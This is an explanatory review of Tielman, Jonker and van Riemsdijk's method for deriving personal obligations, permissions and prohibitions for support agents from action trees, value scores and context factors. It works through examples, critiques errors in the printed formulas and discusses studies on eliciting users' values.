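# Myrthe Tielman's work on deriving norms from users' actions, values and context

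## What a support agent needs to know about its user

A support agent is software that helps a person carry out everyday behaviour, such as taking medicine, travelling or exercising. Some support agents only send reminders, while others help patients monitor their health or guide visually impaired people along a route. In 2018 and 2019, Myrthe Tielman, an artificial intelligence researcher at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues proposed a way for a support agent to calculate personal rules of behaviour for its user. The calculation starts from a description of what the user can do, numbers for how well each action serves what the user cares about, and the user's situation.

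Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2018), in *What should I do?*, illustrate the need for such a method with a man called John. John has back trouble, and his support agent helps him live more healthily, partly by encouraging him not to carry things he doesn't need, such as an umbrella. One day he gets caught in the rain without it and catches a cold. The advice was sensible on most days and was meant to protect John's health, but it went wrong because the agent could not represent how rain changes an umbrella's effect on his health.

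Tielman and her co-authors think it more sustainable to give the agent a representation of the user's reasons than to have developers build in each refinement separately, though they concede that developers could do so. With such a representation, the agent could work out for itself when rain matters, that it should remind John of a job interview earlier than of a drink with friends, and that it should call his doctor about a forgotten pill only if the pill was crucial.

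### The people and the programme

Tielman came to the subject from health care. For her doctorate at Delft, from 2013 to 2017, she developed a virtual coach for people in therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. When TU Delft announced the doctorate, it said the coach could motivate patients to persist with therapy and help them recall traumatic memories as part of exposure therapy. From 2017 to 2019 she was a postdoctoral researcher working on formal representations of human norms and values. According to her staff profile, TU Delft's *Myrthe Tielman*, the aim was to create more trustworthy personal agents. Since 2019 she has been an assistant professor at Delft, where she studies trust between people and AI systems.

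Her co-authors were Catholijn Jonker, a professor at Delft who also had a post at Leiden, and Birna van Riemsdijk, who later moved to the University of Twente. Van Riemsdijk led CoreSAEP (Computational Reasoning for Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners), the programme that funded the work. "Electronic partner", or "e-partner", is the programme's term for a support agent. The Dutch research council NWO awarded van Riemsdijk a personal grant of 800,000 euros for the programme in 2014, but it didn't start until 2017, with an end date of December 2022. The University of Twente's *Computational Reasoning for Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners* describes the aim as software that supports people without requiring them to adapt their way of living to it.

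### Values, norms, and why the agent should recalculate

In this work, a value is something a person considers important in life, such as health, safety or punctuality. Tielman and colleagues chose values as the foundation because they apply across many situations and because psychologists have found them fairly stable over time. That stability makes values worth storing, but John can't decide whether to pick up the umbrella at the front door based on "health" alone.

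A norm does tell him. The word usually refers to a rule that a society imposes on its members, and researchers who build systems of many interacting software agents mostly use it that way. Tielman and colleagues use it for a personal rule: it states that the user must, may or must not do one particular action in a given situation. The three kinds go by the names obligation, permission and prohibition. Written out in full, a norm has five parts:

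- its kind
- the person whose behaviour it concerns
- the larger activity during which it applies
- the action itself
- the set of situational features under which it holds, which may be empty

If we take leaving the house as the larger activity, one of John's norms obliges him to take the umbrella if it is raining when he leaves.

Tielman and colleagues describe their norms as personal preferences for an individual's own behaviour. They use formal legal vocabulary because a program can reason with it, but the agent doesn't forbid John anything, and he faces no penalty for ignoring a prohibition. A norm identifies the behaviour that deserves support, but doesn't settle whether the agent should offer a reminder, make an argument or stay silent.

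*Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners* (van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser, 2015), which set out the vision behind CoreSAEP, argued against fixing such rules at design time three years before the 2018 paper. Its example is geofencing, which uses GPS to put a virtual fence around an area. When used for a child, the system has two built-in rules, that the child should stay inside the fence and that a parent should be alerted immediately if the child leaves. If the other parent comes home early and takes the child along to buy groceries, the system still sends the alert, which frightens the first parent without making the child any safer. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues argued that programming an exception for shopping trips would not solve the problem, because the right rule depends on changing circumstances, such as what people are capable of, who is with them and what counts as unsafe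 in that neighbourhood. They wanted the software to hold its norms explicitly, in a form that people could modify and the program could reason about while running.

The norms in the 2015 paper came from other people, such as parents, caregivers and therapists, who set terms for how the technology should treat its user. The 2018 norms belong to the user alone. The framework can describe sending a text message but cannot represent the recipient. Tielman and colleagues think a social extension would be very useful, but they defend starting with one person, arguing that a support agent must first understand its own user. That order is reasonable, but it leaves out other people's claims, which were an important part of the original vision.

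A year later, in *Deriving norms from actions, values, and context*, Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2019) added an argument about personalisation. Designers often interview prospective users and turn the answers into requirements. The finished system is then the same for every user and doesn't change over the years, although people find different things important and their preferences and situations change. They argue that a norm usually goes out of date because the user's values now relate differently to the available choices. The agent should therefore store that relationship, derive the norms from it, and derive them again when it changes. A user could still edit a norm by hand, and the agent could check the new norm against the existing ones, but relying on manual edits alone would be harder on the user and more likely to leave gaps.

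This seems right, though the facts from which the norms are derived still have to be kept up to date. Psychologists found that values like health are stable, but the agent stores facts about umbrellas and John's back, which are more likely to change. If his back recovers, the agent's records have to change, just as a fixed rule would. But John or his agent needs to correct only that one fact, and the calculation then updates every norm that depends on it.

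### The three inputs

The agent represents what the user can do as an action tree. The idea comes from work that Pietro Pasotti published with Jonker and van Riemsdijk in 2017 on what they called action identification hierarchies, which are diagrams of how people conceive of their actions and the relations between them. Those hierarchies can describe whole patterns of behaviour with several kinds of link. The 2018 method needs only two levels at a time, with one activity at the top and at least two actions below it, and every link between the levels means "is part of". Action B is part of action A if one does B in the course of doing A, and doing A takes more than doing B.

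Some parts of an action are necessary and others are optional. *What Can I Do to Help You?* (Tielman, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2023) illustrates this for a later version of the tree with the example of cycling to work. The user must get the bike keys and ride the route, but putting on a raincoat is optional. The agent only needs to weigh how the raincoat affects the user's values, because someone who is going to cycle needs the keys regardless of how getting them affects those values.

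The 2019 paper adds another kind of tree, whose lower level lists alternative ways to do the activity. For example, going to the doctor might have route A and route B beneath it. The user can take only one route at a time, so the agent has to compare the routes with each other, whereas it can judge each optional part on its own.

The tree doesn't include reasons for acting, so Tielman and colleagues attach numbers to the lower-level actions, one for each value that an action affects. The number is positive if the action promotes the value and negative if it demotes it, and its size shows by how much. If nobody has entered a number, the agent treats the action as having no effect on the value. For John, taking an umbrella has a health value of −1 because carrying things is bad for his back. For someone with a healthy back, the same action might have no health number, which is one way the model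 becomes personal.

The number measures the action's effect on the value, not how much the user cares about the value. Most earlier work recorded both separately. The 2018 paper records only the effect, and notes that importance would be easy to add. Without it, the agent will derive the same norms for two people with identical trees and numbers, even if punctuality matters a great deal to one and hardly at all to the other.

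The remaining input is the situation. A context factor is a feature of the situation that changes how much an action serves a value. It can be the weather, the time of day or year, the location, who the user is with, or any other circumstance that the action's description does not already include. Tielman and colleagues write it as ⟨s, a, v, w⟩, where *s* is a situation, *a* is an action, *v* is a value and *w* is a positive or negative weight that the agent adds to the default number when the situation holds.

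The formula has to include the value because context can change how an action affects one value but not another. On an ordinary day, cycling promotes both health and sustainability. Snow makes cycling clearly less healthy but does not change its sustainability. A factor that attached snow to cycling as a whole could not express this difference, so each factor has to specify one action and one value.

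John's missing piece of knowledge is then a single entry:

⟨rain, taking the umbrella, health, +3⟩

In dry weather the agent has only the default, and the umbrella scores −1 for health. In rain it adds the weight:

−1 + 3 = +2

When it rains, taking the umbrella promotes John's health overall. The −1 for his bad back still counts, but the rain outweighs it. In the full method, the agent adds up such numbers across all the affected values, and the sign of the total determines the kind of norm. John therefore gets a general norm against taking the umbrella and a more specific one in favour of taking it in rain.

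The agent in the original story went wrong because it had no entry for rain. Its default number and arithmetic were fine. Where there is no entry, the method assumes that the relation between action and value is always the same, so the agent cannot tell whether rain makes no difference or nobody has told it about rain. The quality of its advice therefore depends heavily on how completely someone has listed the circumstances that matter.

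The agent also has to find out which circumstances hold, a problem the 2018 paper deliberately leaves to other research. In the umbrella example, the useful situation is a forecast of rain, because John decides at the door, when the sky may still be clear. If the agent applied the factor only once rain was falling, its advice would come too late to keep him dry.

Choosing the numbers is harder than the umbrella example suggests. In the 2019 paper's example, route A to the doctor normally promotes safety by 2 because it has less traffic than route B. Late at night this advantage may disappear, since route B is then quiet too. Tielman and colleagues represent this with a context factor of −5 on route A, which brings it to −3, so taking route A at night demotes safety. But their explanation doesn't quite support that number. If route B empties out at night, it becomes safer without making route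 A more dangerous. A positive factor on route B would fit the explanation better, while −5 on route A would suit a street that is deserted and badly lit after dark. The example is only there to show the mechanics, and the method doesn't depend on it. Still, people naturally explain their choices by comparing options, and the model needs a separate number for each one.

### A description of possibilities, with no record of behaviour

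The "actions" in Tielman's method are an action tree, a description of what the user could do. The method takes this description as given, unlike methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infer what people want from how they behave. The 2019 paper assumes that the agent already has the information and suggests asking users about their habits as one way to get it. Tielman was part of a team that tried this in the summer of 2018 by having users build their own hierarchies in conversation with an agent, as reported in *Dataset for the study on Interactively building a representation of actions* (Balata, Tielman and colleagues, 2018).

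The difference matters because the norms are supposed to capture how the user would wish to act. Bob, an example from the 2023 paper, can drive or cycle to work. He normally drives but would like to cycle more often. A log of his mornings would contain mostly car journeys, and an agent that took the log for his preferences would help him go on driving. *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026), a doctoral thesis that Tielman co-supervised, objects to relying on behavioural data for the same reason. Such data reflects what users have done or are doing, while the agent's purpose is to support the behaviour they desire.

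Before Tielman joined the programme, Pasotti, van Riemsdijk and Jonker of the Delft group had sketched an agent with separate models of the user's actual and desired habits, and a monitor to detect conflicts between them (*Representing human habits*, 2016). The 2023 framework also distinguishes what the user can do, what the user does now, what the user wants to change, and where the user wants help. The 2018 and 2019 papers contain no model of current behaviour. If the agent advises John to take the umbrella on a wet morning and he leaves it in the hall, the tree, the value numbers and the context factors all stay the same, so he will get the same advice on the next wet morning.

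## How the norms are calculated

John's agent gives him the same advice on the next wet morning because it repeats the same calculation with the same numbers. Tielman and colleagues set out that calculation, and the rules for turning it into norms, in a 2018 paper for a workshop held alongside the IJCAI conference. In 2019 they added rules for choosing between alternatives, in a three-page abstract that leaves the full formal framework to future work. Both versions are simple enough to work through by hand.

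### The 2018 procedure

In the 2018 paper, a norm has five parts, written as ⟨kind, person, activity, action, C⟩. C is the set of context factors under which the norm applies, and a norm with an empty C holds by default. The agent goes through the actions below an activity one at a time and derives the norms for each.

For a necessary part of the activity, the agent creates a single obligation with an empty C, whatever the value numbers.

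For an optional part, the agent calculates a value sum: the total of the action's value numbers plus the numbers of the context factors that hold. A positive sum produces an obligation, a sum of zero a permission, and a negative sum a prohibition. The agent works through the possible situations in order:

1. It calculates the sum with no context factors, which gives the default norm.
2. It recalculates the sum for each context factor on its own, and adds a norm only if the sign differs from the default.
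3. It does the same for pairs of factors, then for threes, and so on up to all of them together. It adds a norm only if the sign differs from that of a norm it has already derived for part of the combination.

The 2018 paper illustrates this with a driver getting ready to leave. Finding the car keys is a necessary part of preparing to drive, and taking sunglasses is an optional one. The relevant values are punctuality and safety, and the context factors are bright sun and running late. For illustration, let taking sunglasses score −1 for punctuality and +1 for safety, let bright sun add 3 to safety, and let running late take 2 from punctuality. The keys give the first norm, an obligation. The other four concern the sunglasses:

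| Context factors | Value sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 + 1 = 0 | The driver may take sunglasses |
| Bright sun | 0 + 3 = +3 | The driver must take sunglasses |
| Running late | 0 − 2 = −2 | The driver must not take sunglasses |
| Bright sun and running late | 0 + 3 − 2 = +1 | The driver must take sunglasses |

The last of the paper's five norms settles a conflict. When the driver is late on a sunny morning, the norm for bright sun requires sunglasses and the norm for running late forbids them. Neither norm takes priority, so the agent needs a norm for the two factors together.

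That norm prevails because of the specificity rule, which lawyers call *lex specialis*. When two norms about the same action conflict, the more specific one prevails. In the 2018 version, norm A is more specific than norm B if A's context factors include all of B's and at least one more. In the 2019 version, the norm with the most context factors prevails.

The rule also means that the agent needs no norms for the absence of a factor. John's agent has two umbrella norms and doesn't need a third for "not raining", so it never has to establish that a factor is absent. However, the agent treats an unknown factor as absent, so John gets the dry-weather advice if the weather service is down.

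### Choosing between alternatives

For alternatives such as two routes, Tielman and colleagues compare the options' value sums. The option with the highest sum becomes obligatory and the rest prohibited. If several tie for the highest, the user may choose any of them, and the others remain prohibited.

In the example of going to the doctor, route A scores +2 for safety by day and −3 late at night. Suppose that route B is quicker and scores +1 for efficiency at any hour. By day, A scores higher, so the user must take A and must not take B. Late at night, B scores higher, so the user must take B and must not take A. If B scored +2 instead, the user could take either route by day.

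The options are compared only with each other, so the user can be obliged to do something that demotes their values. If the two routes scored −3 and −4, the agent would still require the first. That makes sense for someone who has to get to the doctor. But the agent forbids the lower-scoring route just as firmly when the gap is one point as when it is twenty, which is less obviously right.

The 2019 abstract also lists four requirements for the set of norms as a whole:

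- The agent should be able to derive it without further input from the user.
- It should allow the greatest possible support for the user's values.
- It should contain no conflicts that the agent can't easily resolve.
- It should contain no redundant norms, meaning norms that would not change what the user does, given the others.

If the user must always take route A, a separate obligation to take it in the rain is redundant. A permission doesn't require the user to do anything, but the agent sometimes needs one to cancel a more general obligation or prohibition.

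The norms contain no information about what to do that isn't already in the value sums. This isn't explicit in the abstract, but it follows from the ban on redundancy. If the agent goes through every combination of factors and adds a norm exactly where the existing ones would give the wrong answer, the finished set, read with the specificity rule, agrees with the value sums in every combination.

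### Two errors in the printed formulas

As printed, the 2018 formulas have two problems, described below, that would sometimes make a program based on them produce the wrong norms. Tielman and colleagues don't discuss either problem, but both are easy to fix.

The first concerns the value sum. The printed formula adds the context number to each of the action's value numbers before totalling them, so the context counts twice for an action that affects two values. Take an action with values of +4 and −1 and a context factor of −2:

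As printed: (4 − 2) + (−1 − 2) = −1, a prohibition

Added once: 4 − 1 − 2 = +1, an obligation

Each context factor must be intended to count only once, since it concerns only one value and the 2019 abstract describes a plain total. The problem doesn't show in the driving example, because the printed formula changes the last three sums to +6, −4 and +2 without changing their signs.

The second problem is in the rule for larger combinations. Suppose an action has a default sum of +3, so the default norm is an obligation, and three context factors, f, g and h, change the sum by −4, −2 and −2. Factor f alone brings the sum to −1, so the agent adds a prohibition for f. Factors g and h each bring it only to +1, so neither gets a norm. Together, g and h bring it to −1, so the agent ought to add a prohibition for that pair.

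Read literally, the formula doesn't add a norm for g and h together. It compares a new combination only with the existing norms that have the most context factors, even if those factors aren't in the combination. The norm for f has one factor and the default has none, so the formula leaves the default out of the comparison. But the default is the only existing norm that applies to g and h, so there is nothing to compare the pair with. When g and h both hold, the agent uses the default and supports an action with a negative value sum.

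The formula could be read more narrowly, so that a norm can exclude another from the comparison only if both are of the same kind. The agent would then catch this case, but it would also add a redundant prohibition for f and g together. A better fix is to compare each combination only with norms whose factors all belong to it. This fits the paper's text, which refers to earlier norms that partly include the same situations.

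### Assumptions behind the value sum

Tielman and colleagues acknowledge that the sum rests on non-trivial assumptions. One is that all values share a scale, so that a gain in safety can make up for a loss of punctuality. With the illustrative numbers the two cancel out, so the driver may take the sunglasses or leave them. An action that affects no values also sums to zero and is also permitted. The norm is therefore the same whether or not the driver faces a trade-off. An agent that could distinguish these cases could use the difference to decide when to ask the user.

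*Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) keeps the two sides separate. In its logic, an agent has an argument for following a plan if the plan promotes a value, and an argument against if it demotes one. The sunglasses would have an argument from safety for them and one from punctuality against them. This keeps the conflict visible, but the agent then needs another way to settle it. The value sum always gives an answer, which is an advantage when someone is about to leave the house.

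Permissions for optional parts are also fragile, since they require a sum of exactly zero. If the sunglasses scored +1.1 for safety instead of +1, the driver would have to take them. The freedom the norms leave therefore depends partly on how coarse the scale is. Treating all small sums as permissions would help, though somebody would have to set the threshold.

The method also assumes that context factors are independent, so that the agent can add their numbers. This goes wrong when two factors describe much the same thing. Suppose someone adds "appointment in ten minutes" to the driving example, also at −2 for punctuality. On a sunny morning when the driver is running late for that appointment, the sum is now 0 + 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the agent advises against sunglasses. Counting the same hurry twice has reversed the advice. A developer could correct the total by defining the combination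 as a separate factor, but would first have to notice the overlap.

The sum leaves out how important each value is to the user. The 2018 paper suggests multiplying each number by that importance, which can change the resulting norm. A driver who cared twice as much about safety as about punctuality would have a default sum of −1 + 2 = +1 and an obligation to take the sunglasses. A driver with the opposite priorities would have a sum of −2 + 1 = −1 and a prohibition on taking them.

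*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) does use a ranking of values, but for a different purpose. Its method helps a policy maker choose rules for a whole society by searching a list of candidates for the set of compatible rules that best fits the society's ranked values. In the running example, people on their way somewhere find litter blocking the path. Kicking it aside scores −1 for civility and +1 for timeliness. Civility ranks higher and counts double, so a rule permitting people to kick litter scores −2 + 1 = −1. The method rejects that rule in favour of one that obliges people to clean up litter in their way. If one person's action tree gave kicking litter the same two scores, the unranked sum would be zero and the person would be permitted to kick it.

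Serramia and colleagues also give separate scores to doing an action and skipping it. Tielman and colleagues score only doing it, so skipping it has to count as zero. This is awkward for something like a daily pill, which may only keep a patient's health steady, while missing a dose does harm. Whoever enters the scores has to remember to give taking the pill a high positive score, even though it doesn't improve the patient's health.

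The agent uses only the sign of a sum, not its size, so sums of −1 and −10 both produce the same plain prohibition. Tielman and colleagues notice that their norms seem to differ in strength. For example, a driver who takes sunglasses when late may lose a minute, while one who doesn't find the keys won't arrive at all. The researchers suggest ranking norms by how much the action promotes or demotes values, or borrowing the idea of sanctions from other systems, but their framework does neither. An agent that can send only two reminders a day would need some ranking of norms to choose which reminders to send.

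The model also leaves out other people. If John has promised to lend a colleague his umbrella, the agent can represent the promise only as a number for one of John's own values, such as loyalty.

The agent judges each optional part separately. Cleaning the windscreen, checking the tyres and fetching sunglasses might each be worth a minute of the driver's time, so the agent would require all three. Doing all three could make the driver late, but the model has no value for the combination. The specificity rule doesn't solve this, because it only settles conflicts between norms about the same action.

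Olson's doctoral thesis, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), discusses software that learns norms from what people tell it, including how to handle conflicts between different actions. In one example, "do not cook in the kitchen" and "you should help" conflict when helping would mean cooking there. Olson describes three common ways to settle conflicts: prefer the most specific norm, the most recent one, or the one from the highest authority. The first is enough for Tielman's agent, because it has only one user and derives all its norms afresh from one current record, so there are no older norms to overrule.

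### Whether the agent needs norms at all

If the norms only repeat the signs of the value sums, the agent could skip them and calculate the sum for the situation at hand. This would also save work, because the user is only in one situation at a time. Deriving the norms with n context factors means checking 2ⁿ combinations for each optional action, which comes to 1,024 for ten factors and more than a million for twenty. Factors that don't affect an action drop out of its calculation, so small trees pose no difficulty.

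In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017) had already built an agent that chooses in this direct way. It orders meals for an elderly person and weighs the values of desire, health, wealth and sustainability. Each value has a target and a current level that falls over time, and the further the level drops below the target, the more important the value becomes. The agent looks for the plan that leaves the smallest weighted shortfall. It picks a frozen meal when all four values are equally important, and toast when wealth overrides the others. Since the levels depend on what the person has recently done, yesterday's dinner can affect today's choice. The norms in the 2018 and 2019 papers ignore this history, though the 2018 paper mentions the mechanism as a possible addition.

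More recent designs also choose directly. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes an agent that generates several plans, then prompts an evaluator to select one by "maximizing the expected value gain" while considering cost and feasibility. The evaluator must explain its choice, but it doesn't produce a set of rules.

The strongest argument for explicit norms is that people can inspect and edit them. John can easily see whether "take the umbrella if it is raining" is right for him, but he can learn very little from the numbers −1 and +3. A physiotherapist could read his norms before the agent acted on any of them. Cranefield and colleagues argue, however, that a few underlying values can explain many different decisions, which is easier for users to follow than a separate rule for every situation. That is a good reason to explain a decision by the value behind it. But someone who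 wants to catch a mistake in advance needs to know what the agent will recommend. They can read this directly from a list of norms if the list is short enough.

Editing a norm is harder than inspecting it. If John changes an obligation into a prohibition, he tells the agent that the value sum should be negative but not which number is wrong, and many corrections would make the sum negative. If the agent doesn't change the numbers, the next calculation will bring the old norm back. Tielman and colleagues propose that the agent check an edited norm against the existing ones and update its knowledge accordingly, but they don't say how it should decide what to update.

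## Asking users which values lie behind their actions

The calculation can't start until somebody supplies the action tree, the value numbers and the context factors. Tielman and colleagues proposed asking the user, and researchers around the group have since tried this in several ways. Getting people to say which values lie behind their actions is called value elicitation. It is slow and people find it difficult, which raises the question of why the agent can't infer the user's values from their existing behaviour.

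### Why not just watch the user?

Berka, Balata and colleagues, including Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, argue in *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents* (2022) that an agent can't learn people's values from their current behaviour. They reason that people whose behaviour already matched their values exactly wouldn't need a system to help them do anything more or different. They add that behavioural data leaves out the reasons for a choice, and that methods built on it tend to fit the majority and serve disabled people badly. Asking also lets users see what information the agent is seeking about them.

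The argument about matching behaviour shows that behaviour is an imperfect record of someone's values, so an agent that relies on behaviour alone will get some of them wrong. It proves less than it is meant to, because an imperfect record can still be informative. A log of Bob's commutes wouldn't show that he wants to cycle more, but it could show that he only cycles in dry weather, which he might not think to mention.

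The visually impaired travellers Berka and colleagues worked with provide a better reason to ask. Many keep to routes they know well, although they often wish they could travel on unfamiliar ones. An agent with only their location data would mistake a limit on what they can do for a preference. In a note, Berka and colleagues allow that an agent could start from behavioural data and build an explicit user model on top of it. That position is easier to defend than the unqualified "cannot" in their main text.

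Jonker had already helped to measure how much can be learned about values and norms from observing actions alone. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The players were simulated, and the sum was 1,000. Two hidden numbers determined a proposer's demands: how much more it valued wealth than fairness, and how much weight it gave to its own values as opposed to the social norm, meaning what the other players seemed to expect. A second program took the demands and searched some 19,000 combinations of the two numbers for those that reproduced them best.

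The program predicted the demands almost perfectly, with a typical error of less than one unit after ten rounds. Recovering the hidden numbers was harder. In the first few rounds, an average of 69 combinations fitted the same demand, and even after ten rounds the program could identify a single combination in only 57% of cases. This rose to 84% when the program asked the player what they would have demanded if an earlier offer had met the opposite response, which took about two questions on average. Playing extra rounds to test the player's limits raised it to 87%, but took about eight rounds.

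Real people would be harder to read than these players, because the program already had the formula behind the players' decisions, there were only two numbers to find, and every player always acted in line with its values. But the 57% makes observation look worse than it was. After ten rounds, the remaining estimates of the wealth and fairness number had a standard deviation of about 0.02, on a range almost 2 wide, so many of the "ambiguous" cases were choices between nearly identical values. The questions that helped were about what the player would do, not what it valued. The results favour combining observation with a few well-chosen questions over relying on either alone.

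### A shorter list of values

In *Linking actions to value categories*, Moonen and Tielman (2020) started from the problem that questions about values are hard to answer. Many people have never thought explicitly about their values, and some don't fully understand the concept. An agent could let them choose from a list of every possible value, but the list would be long. People probably go to work for different reasons than they go to a party, so Moonen and Tielman asked whether the agent could show only the values plausible for the action in question.

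Moonen and Tielman first asked seven researchers and PhD students at Delft, all familiar with work on values, to judge which values lie behind 40 everyday actions. The experts chose from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten categories of values, such as security, tradition and hedonism. For each action, they ranked the three categories most likely to lie behind someone's choice to do it. A first place earned the category 4 points, a second place 2 and a third 1. Any category with at least 9 points went on the short list for that action. Moonen and Tielman chose 9 because it left every action with at least one category.

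| Action | Highest scores | On the short list |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the law | Conformity 22, security 7 | Conformity |
| Exercise | Achievement 13, security 11, self-direction 9 | All three |
| Spend time with family | Tradition 10, hedonism 8, benevolence 6, stimulation 6 | Tradition |

The experts agreed strongly about some actions and hardly at all about others. The cut-off leaves 16 of the 40 actions with a single value category, and none with more than three. Someone who visits their parents because they care about them would probably look for benevolence, but the short list for family time doesn't include it.

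The totals are also odd. Each complete ranking is worth 7 points, so with seven experts every action should total 49. In the published table, none does, and 34 of the 40 actions total 42, which is what six complete rankings would give. Perhaps one expert's answers are missing, though Moonen and Tielman don't mention it. This hardly matters for following the law, where conformity is two points short of the maximum for six people, but it could matter in close cases. For example, one more third place would put hedonism on the list for family time.

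Moonen and Tielman then ran an online experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 231 people who finished the survey, they excluded 64 for failing a control question. They also removed repeat entries, one person who never collected the payment, and 23 people who had answered at least ten questions within a second of seeing them, which left 135 participants. Each participant answered 19 questions about which value would most likely lie behind an action. Half chose from the full list and half from the short one.

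People with the short list answered significantly faster and rated the survey as significantly easier. Moonen and Tielman report the statistical tests but not the average times, so it is unclear how much time the short list saves. Some of the gain must come from having less to read.

Moonen and Tielman also asked how often participants had been able to give the answer they wanted, on a scale from 1 (only some of the questions) to 4 (all of them). The averages were 2.95 with the full list and 3.01 with the short one, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.455). They conclude that they found no evidence that the short list made people feel restricted, which is accurate but only weakly supports using it. As they point out, both averages were high, so the scale may have left too little room at the top for a difference to show (a ceiling effect). Participants also saw only one of the lists,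 and someone who has only seen "tradition" may not realise that "benevolence" would have suited them better. Strangely, people with the full list reported being unable to give the answer they wanted as often as everyone else, which suggests that the question measured something other than missing options.

A more direct test would be to count how often the group with the full list chose a value that the short list would have hidden. *Linking actions to value categories* doesn't report this count, but Tielman and Moonen released a dataset with the paper, and anyone could calculate it if the dataset contains the individual answers.

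### Describing a journey to an agent

A value chosen from a menu gives the agent only a small part of the information it needs. Berka and colleagues tried to collect much more of the user model in a spoken conversation. Their agent asked visually impaired people how they travel, which values each option promotes or demotes, and where they need help. Seven people took part in a Czech version of the study and eight in a later English version. All were native Czech speakers. In the Czech version, an experimenter typed in what participants said because speech recognition for Czech was too unreliable. The English version used automatic speech recognition.

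The word "misalignment" in the paper's title refers to misunderstandings in the conversation, not to support that fails to fit the user's needs. Berka and colleagues found misunderstandings at four levels:

1. Users misunderstood the structure of the model. Some lost track of where they were in the tree, and many trees contained an action with only one action below it, which adds no information.
2. Users misunderstood the concepts. Asked for a value that swimming promotes, someone might answer "presence of a friend", apparently meaning that company makes swimming better. Others named "fear", which reverses the meaning of promoting and demoting a value.
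3. Users didn't know how to answer. A participant who wanted help with every activity had to list them all again, because the agent didn't accept "all of them".
4. The system got the user's words or intentions wrong. It transcribed "by foot" as "buy food", and it took the words "well maybe" for the name of an activity.

The fourth level appeared only in the English version, after speech recognition had replaced the experimenter. Misunderstandings at one level often caused others further down. For example, one participant didn't realise that a value had to be either positively or negatively related to an action, so tried to answer "both". The agent read its interpretations back to the user, which caught some errors. But some participants confirmed wrong interpretations because they didn't notice the mistake or couldn't be bothered to correct it, and these errors went into the user model.

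Berka and colleagues made the conversation much more specific to travel in the English version. The Czech agent had asked for "concretizations" of an action, to any depth. The English one asked for routes to two destinations, a doctor and a restaurant, and then for the parts of each route. It asked about values only for the routes and about abilities only for the parts. Users now chose from seven values (comfort, health, independence, safety, socializing, time-management and wealth), which the researchers had drawn up from the Czech answers and earlier work on visually impaired travellers. The English version also had a tutorial.

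The experimenters noted less confusion about the structure and the concepts, though "value" remained difficult for some people. The simpler tree didn't reduce how much people said, since the finished models contained about as many actions as before. Several participants gave a value that wasn't on the list, but it was usually a synonym for one that was. People also had trouble remembering the options in the spoken list.

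Average usability rose significantly, from 38.2 to 59.7 on a standard scale that runs to 100, but the new score is still only marginally acceptable. Because so many things changed at once, including the language, nobody can say which change helped. The participants' own ratings of confusion are harder to interpret. The average went from 0.71 to 1.88, with higher numbers meaning more confusion, but the scale supposedly ran from 1 to 5, which makes 0.71 impossible. If the researchers counted from zero, users reported more confusion after the redesign, perhaps because of the speech recognition. Berka and colleagues call the two confusion averages very similar. The evidence for the redesign is therefore mostly the usability scores and the experimenters' notes.

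### Getting the numbers

Neither of these studies produces the value numbers and context weights that Tielman and colleagues need for their calculation. Moonen and Tielman's participants named one value per action, and the experts' points measure how often they thought of a category, not how strongly the action affects it. Berka and colleagues recorded only whether the effect was positive or negative. In the English version, they also asked users to rate the importance of each value from 1 to 10, but the 2018 calculation doesn't include importance.

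How important a value is to a user doesn't show how strongly an action affects it. Suppose a traveller rates time-management 8 and comfort 6, and the tram is quicker than walking but less comfortable. If every effect counts as one unit, the tram scores 8 − 6 = +2 and walking scores −8 + 6 = −2, so the agent recommends the tram. But if the tram saves only a minute and is so crowded that its effect on comfort should count three times, the tram scores 8 − 18 = −10 and walking scores +10. The agent should then recommend walking, even though the importance ratings and whether each effect is positive or negative haven't changed.

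The English version has another gap, because it collects values only for routes. Berka and colleagues justify this by saying that people mostly mention parts they can't do without. That may be true of crossing a street, but umbrellas and sunglasses are optional, and optional parts are the ones for which the agent has to calculate a sum. Neither study includes questions about context. Moonen and Tielman mention the weather, the time of day and who the user is with as topics for later work.

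In 2023, five bachelor's students at Delft, working with Jonker and Pei-Yu Chen, asked people directly for the missing numbers. In *The Accuracy of an Audio Interface Designed for Value Elicitation*, Voorneveld (2023) presented 15 people with four choices about health, such as whether to drink water or a less healthy drink. Using a spoken interface, they rated how each option affected each value, choosing from five answers between very negative (−10) and very positive (+10). They then answered the same questions for a particular context, such as a party. The context weight is the second answer minus the first. If drinking water is normally slightly positive for someone's enjoyment (+5) but very negative at a party (−10), the weight is −15.

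This produces the numbers in the form the calculation requires, but users have to answer many questions. Two options, three values and one context factor take 12 questions, and the four scenarios together took 56. With ten context factors instead of one, the 12 questions would become 66.

Afterwards, participants looked at diagrams of their own models and corrected them. Voorneveld's participants changed an average of 3.6 of the 56 numbers, and six of the 15 changed nothing. Kastelein (2023), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of User Values Elicited through a Textual Interface*, asked the same kind of questions in writing, and participants changed about five numbers each. These figures are low, but the test was lenient because people were checking the numbers against answers they had only just given, and four of the 15 participants in each study were the student researchers. Neither study tested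 whether the norms that follow from the numbers would suit the user.

Voorneveld also noticed that people tended to compare the options even when the question concerned only one of them. At a restaurant where everything costs about the same, someone might say that neither healthy nor processed food affects their wealth, although both are expensive and should score −10. This doesn't matter when the agent compares two meals, because both scores are off by the same amount. But when the agent judges an optional action on its own, a ten-point difference could easily turn an obligation into a prohibition.

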